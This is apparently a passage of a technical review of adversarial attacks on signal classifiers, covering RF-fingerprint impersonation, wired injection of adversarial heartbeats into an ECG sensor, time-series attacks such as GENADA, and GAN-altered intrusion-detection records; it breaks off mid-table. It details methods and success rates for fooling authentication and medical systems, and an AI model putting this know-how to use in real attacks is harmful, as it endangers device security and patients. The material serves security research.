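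Despite the paper's title, the attack does not train a GAN. The authenticator takes the place of the discriminator, but its weights never change. The generator learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Training works as follows:

1. The generator first learns to reproduce its input unchanged, so the attack starts from an undistorted signal.
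2. It then reads a signal of 256 complex samples one at a time. For each sample it outputs a Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws the distorted value.
3. The attacker transmits the distorted signal and receives a reward of 1 or 0.
4. To judge the distortion at position t, the attacker keeps the signal up to t, draws the remaining samples again, transmits the result and uses the receiver's answer as the reward r_t.
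5. The program adjusts the generator's weights θ in the direction

ĝ = Σ_t ∇_θ log G_θ(a_t | s_t) · Σ_{t′≥t} r_{t′}

Here s_t is the original sample together with the generator's memory of earlier ones, and a_t is the distorted sample. A further bonus rewards the generator for varying its choices.

The formula needs the gradient of the generator's own probabilities but no gradient from the authenticator, so yes-or-no decisions can train the generator. Shi and colleagues and Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues left open how to do this.

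Training takes many attempts. In simulation at an SNR of 20 dB, it took about 100 updates, each using 256 answers from the receiver, or about 25,600 answers in total. Karunaratne and colleagues suggest spreading these over a day. But the receiver would reject most of the early attempts, and a receiver that locked out a radio after repeated failures would end the training. They leave the case of receivers that stop giving feedback for future work.

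### The distortion limit and the radio test

The receiver must still be able to decode the impersonator's message, so the program changes each sample's I and Q values by at most a fraction ε of their own size. For ε = 0.2, the distortion's power is at most 0.2² = 0.04 times the signal's, a PSR of −14 dB. For ε = 0.4, the largest value tested, the maximum PSR is −8 dB.

The simulation had ten authorised transmitters, each with a slightly different power amplifier. With noise as the only disturbance, the authenticator initially accepted about 7% of the impersonator's signals at low SNR and almost none at high SNR. After the impersonator was trained with ε = 0.2, the authenticator accepted nearly all of its signals at SNRs of 20 dB and above. The same was true on a harder channel with fading, echoes and timing errors. Raising ε increased the impersonator's success rate.

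Karunaratne and colleagues then used eight software-defined radios of the same model, with six as authorised transmitters, one as the impersonator and one as the receiver. The impersonator transmitted its distorted signals and learned from the decisions made on the received signals. Its success rate rose with ε much as it had in simulation at moderate SNRs. They report a success rate above 90% under suitable channel conditions, a figure that covers both the simulations and the testbed.

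The radio test was easier than a real intrusion in one important way. Each authorised radio repeatedly sent the same 256 samples, so the authenticator only had to distinguish versions of one known waveform. The impersonator probably started from that sequence too, in which case its generator learned to distort a single signal. The test doesn't show whether the attack would have worked on packets with changing data, although the simulated packets did carry random bits.

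A further simulation examined whether the generator had copied an authorised device's fingerprint or only found a weakness in the authenticator. Karunaratne and colleagues trained a generator against one authenticator and tested it on others that recognised the same devices. A second authenticator with the same design accepted at least 99.9% of the signals. Authenticators with two other designs accepted 45% to 55% of one generator's signals and 22% to 89% of another's. A true copy should have fooled them all about equally, so Karunaratne and colleagues conclude that the generator had learned adversarial examples. The evidence supports this conclusion, though a partial copy could also explain some of the transfer.

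This generator succeeded without receiving any signal from an authorised device. The authorised devices were still not an unseen target class, because the generator had learned from thousands of the authenticator's responses which signals would pass as theirs.

### Replayed signals and learned filters

*Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2022) measured how well replaying a recording, the obvious alternative to training a generator, works over the air. The classifier identified five radios of the same model with 59% accuracy. When five other radios transmitted their own signals, the classifier mistook each for its target 20% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among five devices. Replaying recordings of the legitimate devices raised this only to 30%. A recording already contains the effects of one radio path, and replaying it adds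 those of a second path and the attacker's own hardware flaws.

Their alternative, FIRNet, is a network that passes the attacker's signal through a short learned filter:

y[n] = Σᵢ φᵢ · x[n − i]

Each output sample y[n] is a weighted sum of the current and earlier input samples, with complex weights φᵢ. Training adjusts the weights so that the classifier outputs the label of a chosen device. Like Karunaratne and colleagues' generator, FIRNet trains against a fixed classifier and is not a GAN. It also takes a real waveform as input instead of random noise.

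With the weights limited to small values, the classifier put every filtered signal in the same class. Looser limits raised the fooling rate to 79% and then to 97%, well above the 59% of genuine signals that the classifier recognised. FIRNet had therefore probably found signals that the classifier recognised more readily than real ones, rather than reproduced the devices' flaws.

It is unclear whether the 97% was measured over the air. Restuccia and colleagues describe a training loop that transmits FIRNet's output, but they do not say that they transmitted it in the reported test. The receiver's equaliser is another reason for doubt. It uses known training symbols in each packet to estimate echoes and remove them, and a filter alters a signal in the same way as echoes do. If the attacker had filtered the whole packet before transmission, the equaliser should have undone most of the change.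 The filter may have acted only on the data part of the packet, or on samples that had already passed through the equaliser.

The claim that FIRNet needs only the classifier's output is also incomplete. Restuccia and colleagues propose training it by gradient descent on the output probabilities, but do not explain how the gradient would get back through the classifier and the radio channel. They suggest counting the receiver's acknowledgements instead, but report no test of this.

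Their larger experiments used recordings of 500 Wi-Fi devices and 500 aircraft, along with synthetic signals of 24 modulations. They altered these signals in software and passed the attacker's part through a simulated channel. These white-box attacks used direct optimisation, with no generator network. A workshop paper of the same title by Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) had already presented them and left black-box attacks for later. The strongest jamming waveform cut the modulation classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 20%.

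The attacker's success at imitation depended heavily on the target. Among the Wi-Fi devices, the attacker could not imitate the ten that the classifier recognised worst, but it imitated three of the ten that the classifier recognised best, with success rates of 28%, 35% and 62%. It is apparently hard to push a classifier towards an answer that it seldom gives for genuine signals.

### Mimicking commercial Wi-Fi devices

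In *Improved RF Fingerprint-based Identity Verification*, Reising, Tyler and colleagues object that both of these testbeds used the same model of radio for attacker and victims. Radios of one model have similar flaws, which makes imitation easier. They instead targeted eight commercial Wi-Fi adapters, using two types of software-defined radio for the attacker, one costing about $4,000 and the other $470.

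The attacker tried replay, an autoencoder and a GAN. The GAN's generator took a preamble (the known opening of a Wi-Fi packet) sent by the attacker's own radio and learned to make it resemble the target's. The discriminator compared the result with recordings of the target, as in an ordinary GAN. The attacker stored the resulting signals and then transmitted them.

This test is stricter than the ones above because the attacker received no feedback from the target system. The target was also a different kind of system, one that performed identity verification, which compares a signal with the stored profile of the one device named as its source and can reject a poor match. It used a support vector machine, which separates two groups by the widest possible margin, and its training data contained none of the attacker's signals.

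Each radio made 24 attacks, three kinds on each of eight devices. Reising and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than 10% of its signals. The table gives the results after the system scaled all preambles to equal energy.

| Processing before verification | $4,000 radio: successful attacks | Highest acceptance rate | $470 radio: successful attacks | Highest acceptance rate |
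|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond energy scaling | 5 of 24 | about 35% | 1 of 24 | 14.5% |
| Matched filtering | 0 of 24 | at most 10% | 3 of 24 | 47.2% |
| Selecting the most informative regions | 7 of 24 | 83.4% | 5 of 24 | 32.4% |

With a matched filter, which compares the signal with the ideal preamble and suppresses noise, the system stopped 45 of the 48 attacks. The three that succeeded were all sent from the cheaper radio and imitated the same adapter, although attacks from that radio had generally been weaker. Selecting the regions of the signal with the most varied content made the system more vulnerable. The GAN had the highest acceptance rate in that test, 83.4%.

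The GAN's advantage over replay was modest. Without the extra processing, replay and the GAN were the most effective attacks, and the only successful attack from the cheaper radio was a replay. An attacker therefore has no strong reason, based on these results, to train a generator, although a generator can do more than replay a recording.

Counting stopped attacks by the 10% criterion also makes the system look safer than it would be without a limit on retries. An attacker who is accepted 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of at least one acceptance in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent.

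### Recorded LoRa signals and new devices

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (December 2025) tested FGSM, PGD and a universal perturbation on real recordings of 20 devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. None of these attacks uses a generator network, so the results provide a baseline for generator-based attacks but no evidence about them.

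The researchers added the perturbations in software to a spectrogram, a picture of how the signal's energy is spread over time and frequency, rather than to the radio waveform. They did this after the receiver had processed the signal to remove the effect of the channel. Overlapping radio waves can reinforce or cancel each other, so the spectrogram of the combined signal is not simply the sum of the separate spectrograms. A real attacker would have to find a waveform that produced the desired change after the receiver's processing. The PSRs in the study also describe power in the spectrogram, so they can't be compared with the PSRs of transmitted perturbations.

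The study is, however, unusually relevant as a test of transfer. In fingerprinting, each device is a class. The researchers computed a universal perturbation from recordings of ten devices and used it against a classifier trained on ten others. All ten victim devices were therefore unseen source classes, absent from the data used for both the perturbation and the surrogate. The attack caused errors on up to 81.7% of signals when the surrogate was a different type of network and the perturbation began only after the attacker had detected the packet, though the study's conclusion gives 80.5% for this combined setting. Random noise of the same power caused errors on only about 0.4%.

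These unseen classes closely resembled the known ones. All the devices used the same protocol and sent the same preamble, and half the devices in the first group were the same type of board as every device in the second. Disguising an unfamiliar modulation could be much harder, because the signal itself would have a different structure.

Other results match the earlier analysis of universal perturbations. As power increased, success levelled off at 90%, the maximum for a perturbation that pushes every packet towards the same one of ten devices. Transfer between networks varied from 49.4% to about 90% and was best between similar designs. Timing mattered more than in Sadeghi and Larsson's attack on modulation classifiers. A perturbation that was aligned with the packet but missed its beginning did better than one sent continuously without alignment.

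### False heartbeats injected by wire

In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tested a physical attack on a medical sensor. They attached an electrode to a volunteer's chest and used a wired circuit to add a small waveform, which they called an adversarial beat, to the measured heart signal. They then fed the combined signal to a classifier that sorts single heartbeats into five classes.

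No generator network made the adversarial beats. The "signal generator" in the paper is the hardware that injects them. Ono and colleagues computed one fixed waveform for each target class, using the classifier's gradients:

maximise E[ log P(t | b + T(δ)) ] − λ · (strength of δ at frequencies the sensor filters out)

Here b is a heartbeat from the training data, δ is the adversarial beat, t is the target class and T is a random shift in time. The first term makes the waveform work on many heartbeats and at many positions. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the waveform from relying on frequencies that the sensor's filter would remove. The result is a targeted universal perturbation.

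In software, the waveform for premature beats from the upper heart (class S) succeeded 65.4% of the time, and the waveform for premature beats from the lower heart (class V) succeeded 56.2% of the time. The physical experiment had ten two-minute trials for each waveform, with 40 injections per trial, and ten control trials without injections. The volunteer had no known heart disorder, so the classifier should have labeled every beat as normal.

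The injections produced about five more S beats or three more V beats per trial than the control, roughly one success in eight injections for S and one in thirteen for V. The control had an error rate of about 7.8%, with an average of 11.6 normal beats per trial classified as S, so the attack added fewer S beats than the classifier produced by mistake without it. The V result is smaller but clearer, because the control produced no V beats.

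The V waveform caused only three beats to be classified as V, but it was much more effective as a non-targeted attack. The average number of beats classified as normal fell from 138.6 to 112.6 per trial, and the classifier assigned about 45 beats to wrong classes other than V.

Ono and colleagues suggest that hardware noise and errors in scaling the waveform to the length of each heartbeat weakened the attack. They also point out that a specialist looking at the trace would notice the injected beats. The experiment involved only one volunteer. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and physical access to the sensor, which is why Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most plausible attackers.

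### Research targets and deployed systems

None of these experiments attacked a system in everyday use. Reising and colleagues imitated commercial devices, and Restuccia and colleagues used recordings of aircraft and Wi-Fi transmitters outside the laboratory, but in each case the researchers trained the target classifier themselves. The results show that some attacks still work with real hardware, but not how well they would work against a commercial product that combines fingerprinting with passwords, encryption or limits on failed attempts.

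The physical experiments also used ordinary computers. Karunaratne and colleagues ran both the generator and the authenticator on a computer and used the radios only to send and receive signals. Ono and colleagues argue that a microcontroller could replace the computer in their injection circuit, but did not build that version.

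## Benchmark studies on sensor and other time-series data

Public archives of labelled time series let researchers test one attack on many kinds of sensor data without building hardware. In these studies the attacker alters the recordings in software, so the success rates are probably higher than the same perturbations would achieve through a real sensor.

### GENADA

The most recent of these attacks dates from August 2026. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train a generator G that takes the signal x and outputs the perturbation

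δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so no sample changes by more than ε. The target classifier f stays frozen, and training minimises its cross-entropy for the wrong label:

CE( f(x + ε · tanh(G(x))), ¬y )

Every task has two classes, and ¬y is the class x does not belong to. If q is the classifier's probability for the true class, this loss equals −log(1 − q), the form Mopuri and colleagues used in NAG. GENADA has no discriminator.

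With two classes, a non-targeted attack is also a targeted one because there is only one wrong class. The attack must push signals from the two classes in opposite directions, and the generator G does not receive the label, so it has to infer the direction from the signal alone.

After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, which moves every sample by exactly ε. They can't use it during training because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An iterative version applies G several times to the altered signal, each time with a fraction of the budget. Its training starts with three steps and adds one per epoch, but the gradient passes back only through the last three steps, which saves memory.

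The data come from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series. PowerCons contains household electricity use, GunPoint hand movements, and Strawberry infrared spectra of fruit purées, which the archive treats as time series. The training sets are small, with 180, 50 and 613 series respectively. The three target classifiers are an LSTM, which processes the series step by step and retains information from earlier steps; ResCNN, a convolutional network; and PatchTST, a transformer that processes the series in short segments. The baselines are FGSM and a ten-step version of it that closely resembles PGD.

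The table gives the share of test series whose predicted class changed.

| Data and target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA | Iterative GENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
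| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

Iterative FGSM beat both versions of GENADA in six of the nine cases. Averaged over all nine, it changed 80% of predictions, compared with 71% for GENADA, 74% for iterative GENADA and 48% for plain FGSM. GENADA's largest win was on PowerCons with the LSTM, where iterative FGSM did worse than plain, single-step FGSM. This is unusual and suggests that the gradient attack worked poorly on this network.

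The comparison also slightly favours the generators over the gradient attacks, which have no generator architecture to select, because Baronov and colleagues tried several architectures and reported the best result for each case.

The perturbations are fairly strong, with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. If the normalised series have unit variance, as is usual, a perturbation of ±ε at every sample has a power of ε², which gives a PSR of about −10.5 to −8 dB.

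GENADA's main advantage, like AdvGAN's, is speed. Baronov and colleagues found that both versions of GENADA were faster than the other attacks they timed, but they show the times only in a scatter plot and give no speed-up factor.

### Black-box claims and a flawed proof

Baronov and colleagues describe the attacker as having no access to the target's weights or gradients, but each training step of GENADA needs those gradients. Like AdvGAN, GENADA is black-box only after training.

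They also report that generators remain effective when their architecture differs from the target's, and take this as support for black-box use, but they give no rates. As described, the test varies the generator's design but still attacks the classifier that supplied the gradients. Using a transformer generator against an LSTM, for example, would therefore not show transfer between classifiers.

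A second training method is closer to a black-box attack. The attacker runs iterative FGSM once on each training series, stores the perturbations and trains the generator to reproduce them. The loss is the squared difference between stored and generated perturbations, with an optional penalty on their size. Once the perturbations are stored, training needs no access to the target.

On Strawberry, the largest dataset, the best of these generators nearly matched iterative FGSM. On GunPoint, the best generator kept most of its strength, while weaker ones lost much of theirs. Baronov and colleagues attribute this to the dataset having only 50 training series.

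They argue correctly that a perfect imitation can't be stronger than the attack it copies, but an imperfect one can be, because a small squared difference from the stored perturbations does not determine how often the classifier errs. One architecture did surpass iterative FGSM on two of the three Strawberry targets.

An appendix offers a theorem that limits how far the generator can fall short of the best possible attack. If the generator can come within η of the best perturbation for every signal, the average shortfall in the classifier's loss is supposed to be at most

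(L/2)η² + g²/(2μ)

Here L bounds how quickly the loss gradient changes, g is the size of the final training gradient, and μ describes how well-behaved the training problem is.

The proof of the first term is wrong because it shows that the generator's loss is not much higher than the best loss, while the claim requires that it is not much lower. The correct first term is ‖∇‖η + (L/2)η², where ∇ is the loss gradient at the best perturbation. This gradient is usually not zero, because the best perturbation tends to lie on the limit. If the loss were linear, for example, L would be zero and the printed term would vanish, but the loss of a generator that missed the best perturbation by η would still fall short by an amount proportional to η.

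Even a corrected theorem would only limit the average shortfall over the training distribution, so it would not cover an absent class.

### Attacking a classifier that has no gradient

GENADA's predecessors date from 2019 and 2020. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) wanted to attack classical methods as well as neural networks. Their two main targets were a fully convolutional network (FCN) and a classifier that uses dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches and compresses two series in time to find their best alignment. The DTW classifier gives a new series the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set and has no gradient for an attack to follow.

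They get around the missing gradient with a surrogate, a small neural network that they call the student.

1. The attacker takes data that the target was not trained on and splits it into two halves with the same mix of classes.
2. The attacker submits the first half to the target. A black-box attacker receives only a label for each series, and a white-box attacker receives a probability for each class.
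3. The student learns to reproduce these answers.
4. For each series x, the program computes the gradient of the student's output for a chosen class t.
5. A generator receives both the series and this gradient, and outputs an altered series x̂.
6. The attacker submits x̂ to the real target.

Karim and colleagues call the generator a gradient adversarial transformation network. With s for the student, its loss is

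β · ‖x̂ − x‖² + ‖s(x̂) − r(s(x), t)‖²

The first term keeps the change small. In the second, the function r raises the probability of class t to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescales the rest, so the generator is trained to produce an output in which t ranks first by a small margin and the other classes keep their order. For the white-box attack on the FCN, the target model replaces the student.

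Unlike AdvGAN or GENADA, this generator needs a gradient at attack time, so the attacker must run the student forwards and backwards for every signal. Karim and colleagues argue that the student is small enough for a portable device, but they did not time it on one.

### Results on series that the generator never received

Karim and colleagues tested 42 UCR datasets, chosen because they contain sensor, heart, eye-movement or blood-pressure data. They counted only series that the target classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They published these counts, which are the numerator of the evasion rate, instead of the rates.

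On the second half of the data, which neither the student nor the generator had received, the white-box attack on the FCN succeeded most often, followed by the two attacks on DTW, which were about equal, and then the black-box attack on the FCN. The text also states that the black-box attack on the FCN did better than the attacks on DTW, but the detailed counts for the first half contradict this on about three-quarters of the datasets. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats, the white-box attack on the FCN succeeded 206 times and the black-box attack 25 times, compared with 102 and 108 for DTW.

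The near tie on DTW makes sense because even the white-box attacker has to use a student model there. Knowing the class probabilities as well as the labels apparently made little difference.

The attacks' success depended a good deal on the choice of class t. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks never succeeded when t was the first class, but succeeded 9, 3 and 1 times when t was the second. Karim and colleagues found it easier to get a series misclassified as a class that it already resembled.

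Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, applied the same method to 18 datasets with 2 to 28 channels. The DTW classifier adds up the distances for the separate channels, and the FCN takes all channels at once. The ranking on unseen series was the same as before. The table gives some of their counts.

| Dataset | Classes | Series in test set | FCN, white-box | FCN, black-box | DTW, white-box | DTW, black-box |
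|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArticularyWordRecognition | 25 | 300 | 223 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 20 | 1,436 | 706 | 9 | 203 | 202 |
| JapaneseVowels | 9 | 370 | 224 | 17 | 33 | 28 |
| PenDigits | 10 | 3,498 | 850 | 129 | 123 | 293 |

The counts do not quite fit the described procedure. If Harford and colleagues split each test set in half, each half of ArticularyWordRecognition would contain only 150 series, fewer than the 223 reported successes. Either the counts cover more than one half or the split was uneven.

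Whichever is true, the gap between white-box and black-box attacks on the FCN is very large. On CharacterTrajectories, the 706 white-box successes are at least 49% of the series, while the 9 black-box successes are about 1% at most. The attack therefore lost nearly all its effectiveness without access to the target's gradients, whereas Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation transferred between radio classifiers with little loss. The student's small training set may partly explain the drop.

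Harford and colleagues conclude that all 18 datasets are vulnerable, but their criterion requires only one success. On Cricket, the four attacks succeeded 15, 1, 1 and 0 times.

In both studies, the unseen series were new examples of classes the generator had already trained on, because the two halves had the same class balance.

### Transfer between wearable sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, varied more attack conditions than any of the generator studies. They computed perturbations on one activity classifier and used them against another that differed in algorithm, wearers, sensor position or dataset. They used gradient and optimisation attacks with no generator network, so their results apply to generators only indirectly. A generator also learns from a source classifier's gradients, and its perturbations would have to transfer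 across the same differences between source and target.

The experiments used three accelerometer datasets, each cut into 2.56-second windows and scaled to the range −1 to 1. UCI contains recordings of 30 people with a smartphone at the waist. MHEALTH contains recordings of 10 people with sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle. Daily Log contains recordings of 7 people who went about their normal day and carried the device wherever they liked.

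The test of transfer between algorithms used a small neural network as the source and five classical classifiers trained on the same data as the targets. With ε = 0.5, iterative FGSM caused errors on 84% to 90% of UCI examples, 80% to 86% of MHEALTH examples and 52% to 80% of Daily Log examples. Attempts to make the targets classify examples as "sitting" were much less successful, with success rates between 0.1% and 72%.

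The Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, fooled the source classifier almost every time but transferred poorly. It caused errors on between 3% and 51% of examples when tested on the other classifiers. A perturbation that only just crosses one classifier's boundary fails against a classifier whose boundary is slightly further away.

Transfer also depended on the source classifier. Perturbations computed on a nearest-neighbour classifier caused errors on 77% to 90% of UCI examples across all six algorithms, while those computed on a decision tree transferred poorly. All of these attacks altered 45 summary statistics of each window instead of the signal itself, so a real attacker would still have to find a movement signal that produces the altered statistics.

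The remaining tests used raw signals and convolutional networks. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh trained the source model on data from half of the people and the target model on data from the other half, non-targeted attacks transferred well, though less so on Daily Log, and targeted attacks mostly failed. The table gives the results for body positions and datasets, using several attacks with ε up to 0.9.

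| Source → target | Non-targeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Chest → left ankle | 0% to 40% | almost 0% |
| Right wrist → chest | up to more than 90% | up to 80% |
| Left ankle → right wrist | up to 98% | 0% |
| UCI → MHEALTH | up to 40.2% | 0% |
| Daily Log → UCI | up to 82.5% | up to 11.7% |

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also transferred an attack from MHEALTH to Daily Log and describe the outcome as very similar to that of the attack from UCI to MHEALTH. They did not test any pair in the opposite direction.

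They attribute the differences between body positions to distance, since the wrist is closer to the chest than the ankle is. This explanation fits the targeted results but not the non-targeted ones, where perturbations from the ankle worked as well on the wrist as those from the wrist did on the chest.

The highest rates also required an ε of 0.9, which allows each reading to move by 45% of the data's full range. At ε = 0.1, no attack from UCI on MHEALTH succeeded more than 0.2% of the time, and the best non-targeted attack from Daily Log on UCI reached 25%. Without a comparison with random noise of the same size, it is unclear how much of the success at ε = 0.9 came from the shape of the perturbation.

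Their reported success rates also don't match their definition of success. They define non-targeted success as the share of all adversarial examples that the target classifier does not assign to their true class. But the ankle classifier labelled only 18.75% of unaltered chest signals correctly, so by this definition an attacker who changed nothing would already score 81%. The reported range of 0% to 40% must come from a different count, perhaps one restricted to signals that the target classified correctly before the attack.

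The transfer between datasets could have tested unseen classes, because MHEALTH includes activities missing from UCI, but the published rates do not separate those activities from the shared ones.

### A noise-fed generator for speaker recognition

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations Generative Network for Speaker Recognition* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adapts Hayes and Danezis's noise-fed generator to attack SincNet, which identifies speakers from raw audio. The generator turns 100 random numbers into a 200-millisecond sound of 3,200 samples, which repeats until it covers the whole recording.

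Training maximises R − λD, where D is the distortion of the speech and λ sets its weight. For a non-targeted attack, R resembles Hayes and Danezis's loss term. It is the margin of the highest-scoring wrong speaker over the true speaker, capped at 10. A targeted attack uses the chosen speaker's margin instead.

| Data and attack | Success | Speech-to-perturbation ratio | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT (462 speakers), non-targeted | 97.0% | 49.87 dB | 3.00 |
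| LibriSpeech (2,484 speakers), non-targeted | 96.3% | 31.15 dB | 2.33 |
| TIMIT, targeted, average of five speakers | 97.2% | 48.53 dB | 2.48 |
| LibriSpeech, targeted, average of five speakers | 64.1% | 29.94 dB | 2.11 |

Without an attack, the classifier's error rates were 1.52% on TIMIT and 0.30% on LibriSpeech, so the non-targeted figures are close to evasion rates. Targeted success on LibriSpeech ranged from 40.8% to 95.5%, depending on the speaker being imitated.

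PESQ is a standard estimate of perceived speech quality, on a scale from −0.5 to 4.5. Li and colleagues interpret a score of 3.00 as noticeable but not intrusive noise and 2.33 as slightly intrusive noise, so these perturbations are audible.

The decibel figures are harder to interpret because the printed formula multiplies the logarithm of a ratio of Euclidean norms by ten, although power depends on the squares of the norms. If the formula is taken literally, 49.87 dB would be almost 100 dB by the usual convention, and the perturbation would be far too quiet for anyone to notice, so the PESQ scores are the better guide to audibility.

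Li and colleagues point out that loud random noise can also cause many errors in a non-targeted attack. On TIMIT, their 200-millisecond perturbations caused more errors than random noise with the same distortion. Their 600-millisecond perturbations caused fewer errors than random noise once the ratio rose above about 52 dB, possibly because a longer waveform needs more training. The targeted results are stronger evidence that the generator learned something specific, since random noise would hardly ever make the classifier output one particular speaker out of 462.

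The perturbations were added to the recordings digitally, so the tests did not include a loudspeaker or room echoes, which would alter the waveform much as a radio channel does. The test speakers were also in the training set. TIMIT's 2,310 training recordings and 1,386 test recordings work out to five training and three test recordings for each of the 462 speakers.

### Plausible sensor signals

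Sadeghi and Larsson's noise-based limit suits radio, where nobody looks at the waveform. But a doctor may examine an electrocardiogram (ECG), whose trace is mostly smooth and whose shape has a medical meaning. Even a weak perturbation can make the trace look unlike anything a heart could produce.

Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that PGD leaves square-wave artefacts in the trace. The sign function is the likely cause, because it pushes neighbouring samples up or down by the same amount with nothing in between. To avoid the artefacts, they optimised a raw perturbation θ and smoothed it before adding it to the signal:

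x̂ = x + (1/5) · Σᵢ (θ ⊛ Kᵢ)

The symbol ⊛ denotes a moving weighted average, and the five sets of weights Kᵢ are bell-shaped curves spanning 5 to 19 samples. Because the optimisation includes the smoothing, it finds perturbations that still work after being smoothed.

The smoothed attack changed the classifier's answer on 74% of the recordings it had classified correctly. Two clinicians then compared altered traces with their originals and picked out the altered one in 95% of pairs for PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the smoothed perturbations were hard but not impossible to spot.

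Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, built smoothness into the measure of size instead. They argue that people judge a curve by its overall shape, while the usual norms add up the changes at individual samples. Their measure is the variance of the steps between neighbouring values of the perturbation:

d(δ) = var(δᵢ − δᵢ₋₁)

A straight slope also makes d zero, since all the steps are then equal, although they state that only a constant shift does. A slow slope is harmless here because real ECG traces often drift.

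A survey asked 57 participants to compare altered traces with the original, and in 81% of comparisons most people judged the smooth version closer than one limited by the Euclidean norm. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including those limited by the Euclidean norm. Evidently, an attacker who only has to preserve the diagnosis has more freedom than one whose changes must be hard to notice on close inspection.

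Chen and colleagues also made perturbations that tolerate the filters in an ECG device and random shifts in time. They computed each from one recording and added it, in software, to 100 other recordings of the same class. Success rates ranged from 97.5% to 100% when the perturbation covered 30 seconds, and usually fell sharply when it was shorter. Ono and colleagues had far less success with the much shorter waveforms they injected by wire.

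None of these ECG attacks uses a generator, but their artefacts are relevant to GENADA. GENADA's final sign function limits the perturbation to two values, so it is always a square wave. With ε = 0.3 and unit variance, each change of sign is a jump of 0.6 standard deviations between consecutive samples. Baronov and colleagues report visible artefacts from both GENADA and the gradient attacks, with neither consistently smoother, and suggest adding a discriminator. Smoothing the generator's output would be simpler. A weighted average is differentiable, so the generator could be trained with the smoothing in place, much as the CrCu-SFAA generator is trained with a frequency filter.

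A smooth perturbation could still be detected in motion-sensor data. When a person sits still, an accelerometer measures only gravity, so the squares of its three axis readings must add up to a constant. A perturbation that changes each axis separately, within the same ε, can break this relation even if every curve looks smooth. A program that checks the sum could then detect the attack without using any information about the classifier.

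## Tests on categories the generator never saw

No published study seems to have trained an attack generator without one modulation, transmitter or activity and then measured how well it attacks the missing one. The claim that these generators work on unseen categories therefore appears not to have been tested directly. This gap is clearer in radio than in wearable and medical sensing, where the work is scattered across more fields and such an experiment would be easier to overlook.

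The closest result for signals is the LoRa fingerprinting attack, in which a perturbation computed from ten devices also worked on ten others. But the attack used a single stored perturbation rather than a generator's output, and the devices were very similar. The rest of the evidence is indirect and comes mostly from network traffic and images.

### Forging a device from a recording

A generator could imitate a device absent from its training if it took a recording of that device as input. In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) describe an attack on Bluetooth fingerprinting that has this form. A neural network, HWE, reads a recorded signal x_T from the target device and estimates eight numbers that describe its hardware flaws. They include the error in its carrier frequency, the imbalance between its I and Q channels and the distortion of its pulse shape. A fixed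 formula, Mod, then builds a new signal with those flaws and any message d_A the attacker chooses:

x_A = Mod(d_A, HWE(x_T))

To train the network, the program demodulates a recorded signal, estimates its flaws, and tries to rebuild the signal from the demodulated data and the estimated flaws. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know any device's true flaws.

This design doesn't tie the estimator to a fixed list of devices, so an attacker could give it a recording of a new one. The estimates would probably be good if the new device's flaws lay within the range covered in training. But Albousayri and Hamdaoui set out to test changes in the receiver, channel, location and type of link rather than new devices.

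A second version of the attack refines the forged signal with up to 200 gradient steps on a surrogate classifier. Each step raises the surrogate's score for the target device, so the surrogate must have a label for that device. To imitate a new device this way, an attacker would have to retrain the surrogate, even if the estimator needed no change.

### Network attacks, one category at a time

Two studies of intrusion detection generate malicious traffic by category, but they train and test each generator on the same category, so they do not test transfer to unseen categories.

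*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) used NSL-KDD, a dataset that summarises each network connection with 41 features. The generator takes a real attack record and nine random numbers and outputs an altered record. A surrogate discriminator learns to reproduce the intrusion detector's classifications, and the generator learns to produce records that the discriminator classifies as normal.

The generator must leave some features alone, because changing them would stop the attack from working. Lin and colleagues call these the functional features. For denial of service (DoS), which floods a machine with requests, they are the basic facts of the connection and the traffic in the previous two seconds. For U2R, in which a user seizes administrator rights, and R2L, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, they include the content of the connection instead of the recent traffic.

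Msika, Quintero and Khomh (2019), in *SIGMA*, sorted the eleven attack types in the newer CICIDS2017 dataset into four groups and trained a separate generator for each. Each generator turns random numbers into a record, and the program then copies in the functional features of a real attack. The table gives the range of detection rates across the seven detectors in the first study and the four in the second.

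| Study | Category in both training and test | Detected before alteration | Detected after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | DoS | 73.3% to 84.9% | 0% to 1.6% |
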